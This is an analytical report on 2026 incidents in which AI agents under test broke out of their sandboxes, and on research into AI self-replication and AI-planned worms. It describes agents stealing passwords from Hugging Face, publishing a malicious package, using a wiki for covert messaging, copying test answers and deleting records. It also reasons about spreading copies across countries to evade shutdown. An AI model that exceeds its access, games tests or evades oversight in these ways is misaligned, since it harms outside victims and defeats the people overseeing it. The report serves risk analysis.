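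According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, gained full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and took passwords and some internal data.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network. Its staff then found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, they told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible.

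Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes earlier warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to the same type of test and decided they did not need to stop it.

The agents also used accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two. According to the technical report, they also took over a program run by a customer of Modal, an American cloud company. The report does not name the customer or the service where the agents kept most of their files.

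OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, Axios reported, and OpenAI had to rebuild part of its infrastructure, shut down the research model and pause other work. There is no monetary estimate of these losses or of Hugging Face's, so nobody can calculate a spillover ratio. But much of the known harm fell on the developer, and the main outside victim was in the same country.

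### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude might have had internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. In each test, Claude was asked to find secret information on a fictional company's machine and told that it had no internet access.

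In four of the six runs, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that Claude had deleted some records.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the Python registry. PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware and had no connection to the test. Claude used passwords from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

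In the sixth run, a research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the system as real and unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the organisations three days later. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that it stopped only when its computing budget ran out. Each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no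 other case as severe. By then it had notified everyone affected.

Anthropic has not disclosed the victims' countries. The best basis for a rough estimate is the 15 systems that ran the package. If half of the computers that install new packages were American and the 15 were independent of each other, the chance that all 15 were in the United States would be about 1 in 33,000. If 90% were American, it would be about 1 in 5. Several of the systems may have belonged to the same company, which would raise these chances, but some of the harm probably still happened abroad.

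Irregular, the company that built the tests, is Israeli (Freestone, 2026, *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*). An American model could therefore have harmed a company in a third country because of a mistake in an Israeli test.

### Meta, Google and a British test

Irregular was also testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 when the model got into another organisation's system. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) says that the company disclosed the incident on 5 August but did not identify the victim. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the model altered the victim's internal systems.

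In three cases, Google's Gemini model got into protected systems and stopped each time after determining that it had reached a real company, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Google knew about the cases in July but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. It said they did not warrant public disclosure because the model had caused no harm.

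The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. On 4 August, it reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The actions involved the code-hosting site GitHub, and UK AISI told the company before publishing its report. It was the clearest real-world case the institute had seen of risks from autonomy and deception appearing without specific prompting.

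In this case, an American model being tested by a British institute acted on GitHub, an American platform. But GitHub has users all over the world, so the people who had to deal with the model's actions may have been outside the United States.

### A Chinese model and an American website

Kimi K3 is another of Moonshot's open-weight models. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, the American company Frontier Security reported in August that the model had got out of a test environment developed by the British institute. Instead of solving the task, Kimi K3 went online and copied the answers from GitHub. It did not hack anyone, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

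*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model or the test's configuration was to blame. Either way, a model built in China reached an American website that its testers had not meant it to use. Because anyone can download Kimi K3, the same thing could happen in a test that its developer, Moonshot, never hears about.

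ROME, an experimental agent that ran on the Chinese company Alibaba's cloud service, may be a second example. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME mined cryptocurrency without permission and connected to an outside computer, and that its developers said its task required neither. Without knowing where that computer was, we cannot tell whether the agent crossed a border.

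### Messages on other people's websites

The incident least like hacking had known victims in the most countries. From May 2026, thousands of AI agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, to exchange answers to test questions. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August.

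About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident. The researchers think OpenAI had asked the agents difficult research questions and let them read the web but not post anything.

The site's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents responded by creating backups. Activity dropped after visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses looked at the site on 21 June, but a few edits continued until early July, according to tbreak.

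Investigators soon found traces of the same agents on other sites. Satter and Seetharaman compared six sets of findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. All the investigators they spoke to agreed on more than 10 further sites, one counted 18, and the group that discovered the DseWiki edits counted 23. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a separate group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Nobody could yet link most of those sites to a particular company.

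The sites the agents reached included the personal websites of two Polish technology workers and link-shortening services run by the University of Toronto in Canada and Vanderbilt University in the United States. The agents also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry site that a Massachusetts teacher had set up. They used other people's access keys to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site, although the data were meant for the public (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

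### Where the affected systems were

The table lists the location of each affected organisation or site owner, because the location of the actual machines is mostly unknown.

| Developer | Country of origin | What the agents reached | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Hugging Face | United States |
| OpenAI | United States | A Modal customer and accounts on four other services | Not disclosed |
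| OpenAI | United States | DseWiki and between 10 and 23 other sites | Austria, Poland, Canada, the United States and unknown places |
| Anthropic | United States | At least four organisations, and 15 systems that ran a harmful package | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, in a British test | United States | GitHub | United States |
| Meta | United States | One organisation | Not disclosed |
| Google | United States | Protected systems in three cases | Not disclosed |
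| Moonshot, in an American test | China | GitHub, without a break-in | United States |

Even DseWiki is hard to assign to one country. News reports call it a German site, but Helmut Leitner, the retired software developer who hosts it, lives in Austria. He hosts six of the affected wikis.

Those six, the two Polish websites and the Toronto service make at least nine sites with foreign ties. If the highest count is right, the agents used 24 sites, including DseWiki. Even if the other 15 were all American, the combined spillover ratio *s* for other countries would be 9/15, or 0.6, by number of sites. The ratio would be much higher by number of edits, because DseWiki had more than 15,000 edits and most of the other finds were small. But these counts cover minor nuisances. The break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious, and it affected an American company.

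### What attracted the agents

None of the known explanations for these targets involves a country. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because it might have the answers to their test, and Kimi K3 went to GitHub because the answers to its test were there. Anthropic's agents reached one victim because of its name and another because it automatically installed new packages. DseWiki had an editing system that the agents could use despite their restrictions. The FBI's site had the numbers that a task required.

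A worm's spread depends on where the vulnerable machines are. For these agents, the location of useful information also mattered, and much of the information about AI tests is on American websites. This makes harm from an American agent look more local than harm from a Chinese one.

In an invented example, American organisations run 70% of the sites an agent might find useful, Chinese organisations run 5%, and organisations in other countries run the rest. If the agent chooses among the sites at random and does equal harm at each, *s* for China is 5/70, or about 0.07, when the agent is American, and *s* for the United States is 70/5, or 14, when the agent is Chinese. As with Code Red, the country of origin changes the ratio even though the victims are the same.

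For American national interest, the most important version of the locality assumption is that a Chinese accident would harm only China. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, went straight to an American site, although this is a single case and it caused no harm. No public case shows an American agent reaching a Chinese system, but most of the victims in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases are unidentified.

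Where an agent goes depends on its task. An agent that needed Chinese customs records would search Chinese sites, while one that managed a company's accounts might never leave that company's network. The agents in the tests had hard or impossible tasks and answers to look for online, which gave them more reason to access other people's computers than most office work would.

### How long the victims waited

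Hugging Face was unusual because it noticed the intrusion itself within days. Anthropic took up to nearly four months after the attack to tell its first victims. The January incident went undiscovered for at least six months, a delay closer to that of the SolarWinds case than to that of the CrowdStrike outage.

The developer usually has the best evidence, because it can record everything an agent does, while the victim sees only the part that affected it. Victims therefore depend on the developer to search its records and contact them. Anthropic had every transcript but still needed two searches to find its fourth case.

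DseWiki's moderator could see the edits but had no obvious way to know who was responsible. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before outside researchers made it public on 4 September. Leitner said that OpenAI had still not been in touch by 9 September, roughly four months after the activity began. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting the site owners.

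OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing the most severe cases first and also looking at "spam-like activity" (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). This order is sensible for a company with many records to check, but the owner of a small foreign website may wait longest. OpenAI also said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such incidents, and promised to publish a framework.

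This is harder with an open-weight model, because the records stay with whoever runs the copy. The developer cannot search them, and a careless user may not keep any.

### How much these cases prove

The harm was small compared with that from NotPetya or even Slammer. No airline cancelled flights and no hospital lost its computers. Satter and Seetharaman describe the messages on the extra websites as closer to spam than to hacking, and DseWiki's operator spent only hours cleaning up. The agents' efforts to tamper with DseWiki itself were more serious. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called them a hacking attempt, a description OpenAI disputes.

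At Hugging Face, the agents' narrow aim limited the damage more than restrictions on their access did. They had full control of at least one server and administrator-level access to a group of others, but they were looking for test answers, so they copied data and did not destroy it. If their task had involved deleting or encrypting files, they could have done much more damage with the same access. None of these agents is known to have copied itself to another machine, which would have made it harder to stop.

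In July, Anthropic first described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test. On this view, better test equipment would solve most of the problem. Anthropic partly withdrew that account in September. It still thinks properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents, but it also found that Claude had dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing its tasks.

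Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents in simulations. In one simulation with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. The models correctly said they were in a simulation, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

Most of the agents also ran without the safeguards that companies put on their public products. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. This is a good reason to expect fewer such accidents among ordinary users. In the two-country game, better safeguards lower the chance of misbehaviour, *p*, and a narrow task lowers the harm, *L*, but neither changes *s*.

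AI agents could protect foreign and domestic victims equally by stopping when they recognise that they have entered real companies' systems. Both Gemini and Anthropic's research model did this. Stuxnet had a somewhat similar limit, a fixed rule that kept its payload from acting on the wrong machine. But the research model relied on its own judgement, which was inconsistent. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack in most of the repetitions.

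The strongest evidence that harm stays in the country that built the AI is that Hugging Face, GitHub, Vanderbilt and the FBI are all in the United States, where most of the agents came from. But useful sites are concentrated there, which explains this at least as well as any barrier at the border does. In the DseWiki case, American agents searching for useful sites went to sites in Austria, Poland and Canada.

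### The response from other countries

American officials could put pressure on the companies directly. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 7 August. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

In October, the European Commission's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

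Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act. A fine would make an American company pay for harm in Europe, although it would not compensate the victims. In the two-country game, making the company pay weakens the incentive to race.

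Euronews said the requests covered the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first three incidents. It did not mention the messages on DseWiki and the Polish websites, although that is the incident with publicly known victims in the EU.

The AI Act also exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some lawyers doubt the Act applies to these incidents, which happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act protects Europeans from a model that an American company sells them, but not from one that reaches their computers while the company is still testing it.

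## Whether an AI system can copy itself to machines in other countries

In the 2026 incidents, the models ran on servers controlled by their developers or testers, who could switch them off. That would not be enough to stop a model that had copied itself to a machine in another country. Researchers showed in 2026 that models can make such copies, once in a chain through four countries. But they told the models to spread and gave them easy targets. There is no public record of an AI model copying its own weights onto an outsider's machine except in tests.

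### What a copy needs

A model that copies itself needs more than a conventional worm does:

- It needs access to another machine, with enough control to install software there.
- It needs its weights on that machine, along with the software that runs them and the harness that lets the model act.
- The machine needs enough memory and suitable chips to run the model at a useful speed.
- The copy has to keep running, so the machine's owner must either not notice it or be unable to remove it.

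In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tested skills like these separately, but not whether a model could do everything in sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed ten tries, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Pan and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the full sequence, using an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had already given it access to the other machine.

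### A chain from Canada to India

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, also tested whether an agent could break into the machine that would receive the copy. In their main tests, the agent ran on one machine, and a second machine ran a web application with a deliberate flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

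The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT could not, because their developers keep the weights on their own servers, so these models copied the weights of the largest Qwen model instead. The table gives each model's success rate when it accepted the task, and its rate with refusals counted as failures.

| Model | Weights copied | Successful runs | Success rate | Rate including refusals |
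|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
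| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

Claude's rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. Refusals offered little protection because they often depended on how the researchers worded the task.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Excluding refusals, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs against a second machine and 6% against a third. If the steps were independent, about one attempt in 1,000 would complete all three, although a real agent could try again after a failure.

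In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model started on a rented machine in Canada, broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then spread to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped it while the copy in India was still working.

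National borders didn't hinder the copying, but the researchers had chosen the countries and told each copy which machine to attack, so the route doesn't show where a model would go by itself.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

A worm can use an AI model without putting the model on every machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each target. It is designed to install the model only on machines with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. Copies of the worm on other machines send their queries to the machines with GPUs.

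The team released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm identified the flaw on an average of 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. In two runs, it reached a seventh generation of copies.

These copies did not include the model. The team had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so the worm sent all its queries to a shared pool of chips running the model. In a separate test, the worm set up a working model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

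The AI worm took about five days to reach half the network because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. The Slammer worm, by comparison, infected nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within minutes. Defenders would have more time to react to an AI worm like this one, although faster chips and models would reduce that time.

Repairing one flaw would stop most conventional worms but not this one. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. When the team supplied published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

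The worm also rewrote its own code a few times to get past security controls on the test machines. The team had put the worm's containment outside those machines, where the worm could not change it. A kill switch inside an AI agent's software might not survive this kind of rewriting.

### What the test networks left out

Every machine in the network had at least one flaw the worm could exploit. No antivirus software or active firewall protected the machines, nobody tried to remove the worm, and each machine could contact all the others. Many real companies patch most of their machines and divide their networks into sections.

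Palisade's targets were easy too. Each had a single simple flaw and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The agent knew which machine to attack, and that machine had suitable chips. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

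A worm could spread much more slowly just because fewer machines were vulnerable. If only one machine in ten had a usable flaw, and the worm spent as long on each machine it couldn't infect as on each one it could, it would need about 50 days instead of five to reach half of the vulnerable machines. Defenders would have that time to notice its failed attempts.

The tests also understate what a determined attacker could do. Neither team trained its model for the task, and Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide.

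### How long a copy takes to send

A model with 122 billion parameters takes up 122 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte, which is about 300 million times the size of the 404-byte Slammer worm. The time to send it at 1 gigabit per second is:

122 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 976 seconds

In Palisade's tests, the largest Qwen model took up about 119 gigabytes, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Sending a file of that size would take about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, and more than 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

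An open-weight model may not have to send its weights to the new machine. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded them there from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it. This avoids a slow transfer, but Hugging Face could block the download if it learned of the problem, which would help only if no other site had the file.

Size is a much bigger obstacle for the most capable models. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of them. At one byte per parameter, a model that size would take 11 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and would need at least 63 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos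 could not currently replicate because it needs so many resources. Such a model would also first have to copy its weights out of its developer's systems.

### Which machines could run it, and where they are

Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, does not publish how many it ships. Guan and colleagues estimate from its revenue and reported prices that it shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years. Most have enough memory for a single chip to run the worm's model.

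Few of these chips are likely to be in machines that an agent could break into from the internet. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside a test. Their numbers support this. If each copy of the smaller Qwen model tried to copy itself once an hour, succeeded a third of the time and always had a new target, the copies would outnumber all 20 million chips in about two and a half days. At that rate, only a shortage of reachable machines would slow the spread.

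The estimate by Guan and colleagues does not divide the chips by country. If the model copied itself at random to machines it could reach and use, its copies would soon cross borders, as a randomly searching worm does, and the spillover ratio *s* would depend on the model's origin. If the United States had 60% of those machines, China had 10%, and each copy did equal harm, *s* would be about 0.17 for China if the model was American and 6 for the United States if it was Chinese.

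Restricting China's access to advanced chips, which Anthropic recommends as a way to win the race, would increase this imbalance. Fewer machines in China would be able to run a Chinese model that copied itself, so a larger share of its copies would be abroad.

### Copies on household devices

Smaller models may not need data-centre chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe experiments at Anthropic in which they split a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

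At that speed, an answer of 300 tokens takes about 13 minutes. If attacking one new device took 300 such answers, the attack would take 2.7 days. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of infected devices would double over days.

Zhou and Freeman also tested copying on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), one of them should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate.

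The emulated devices did not require a login, so the success rate is an upper limit. They were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had set up the experiment to succeed, but had not demonstrated self-replication. Kurtzer is right that no single model in the test broke into a cheap device, ran on it and spread from there. The researchers acknowledge this, writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

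Saxton tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on a cheap computer that controls part of his house. He gave it a list of three devices, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model that makes such mistakes would work poorly as a worm, although larger models can learn from earlier failures. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

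Copies on household devices would probably end up in different countries than copies in data centres would. The Mirai botnet, which infected similar devices, was most common in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. If the number of copies of a self-copying model doubled every three days, it would take about 58 days to grow from one device to 600,000 devices, Mirai's peak. People would have weeks to respond, but they would have to act in many countries, and there would be no central server to switch off.

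### Acting abroad without a copy

A model can harm another country without leaving its developer's servers. OpenAI's agents edited DseWiki from wherever OpenAI was running them, and they needed only an internet connection. Neither the size of the model nor the chips in the machines it reached mattered. For the near future, the most capable models are much more likely to cause harm abroad this way than by copying themselves to machines there.

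If a misbehaving AI system runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can shut it down, but only after noticing the problem. If a Chinese agent attacked American companies from a server in Shanghai, the American government could block some of its traffic but could not switch it off. If the agent had copied itself to a machine in Virginia, police there could seize that machine, but other copies could keep running elsewhere. Copying therefore gives the victim's country some control over the machines on its own territory, but the country of origin can no longer stop every copy at once.

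A model can also leave behind self-replicating malware, which is much smaller than the model and does not need its weights to spread. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents had to rewrite the same program in different languages without knowing about one another. When they noticed changes that conflicted with their own, they created self-replicating malware within four hours to attack one another. If such malware got out of a test, it could spread like any conventional worm, and switching off the model would not remove it.

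### If a system had aims of its own

Self-copying counts as misbehaviour only if the system starts it without being asked, since releasing a self-copying model on purpose would be misuse. Air and colleagues explain that a system might do this because an agent with a long task is more likely to finish it if it keeps running and has more computing power. Avoiding shutdown can therefore help with almost any aim. Training agents for longer and more independent work could encourage this behaviour. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat, which it called rogue replication.

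Such a system would have a reason to copy itself to machines in several countries. A police force or court usually has authority in only one country, so copies in other countries would be harder to remove.

Suppose each country has a 90% chance of finding and removing every copy on its territory before any can spread again. The chance of removing all the copies is then 90% if they are in one country, 59% if they are spread across five, and 12% if they are spread across 20. If one government refuses to help, the chance could be close to zero. According to Futurism, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, has warned that nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI that has copied itself to thousands of computers around the world.

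The first country to find a copy could tell the others what to look for, so their chances of finding copies would not be independent. More copies also make it more likely that somebody finds one. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of being noticed in a month, the chance that somebody noticed at least one of 20 copies would be 64%. A system trying to avoid shutdown might therefore do better with a few hidden copies than with thousands.

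A model that can copy itself may not try to. In experiments cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In another test, over half of the models tried to replicate when researchers put them under pressure and gave them access to a group of servers. In both cases, researchers had set up situations likely to produce the behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

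A model might also be unable to reproduce its aims by copying a different model. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of Qwen. That copy could receive Claude's instructions, but it would not have any aims that Claude had acquired in training. Copying is therefore a much less useful way to survive for a model that cannot access its own weights.

### Cost, detection and removal

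Running a copy on a rented machine costs money. The smaller Qwen models run on one chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $8,800 to $17,500 a year. The largest one needs two chips of a more powerful type, which together cost $44,000 to $70,000 a year. A rogue model would have to earn or steal that money, and the cloud company could close its account. Stolen computing time is free, but the machine's owner may notice that an expensive chip is suddenly busy.

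Moving a model also leaves traces. Experts told Live Science that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that the transfers, chip use and network scanning are visible in principle, but point out that companies working with AI move large models all the time. They also cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, while the worm built by Guan and colleagues reached half its network in five days.

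Removing copies one by one may not be enough either. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines. Internet providers had months to reduce Mirai infections on their networks, and Mirai could not plan a new attack when an old one stopped working.

These objections are strongest for the largest models, which need many expensive chips in one place. They are much weaker for small open-weight models, which can spread more easily but are currently less capable.

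### Looking for cases outside tests

None of the published accounts of the 2026 incidents describes a model copying itself. The record may be incomplete, however, because Anthropic took at least six months to discover one of its incidents. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

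Companies' safety policies now give self-copying less weight than they once did. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but it downgraded this test in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer determines whether the company can release the model.
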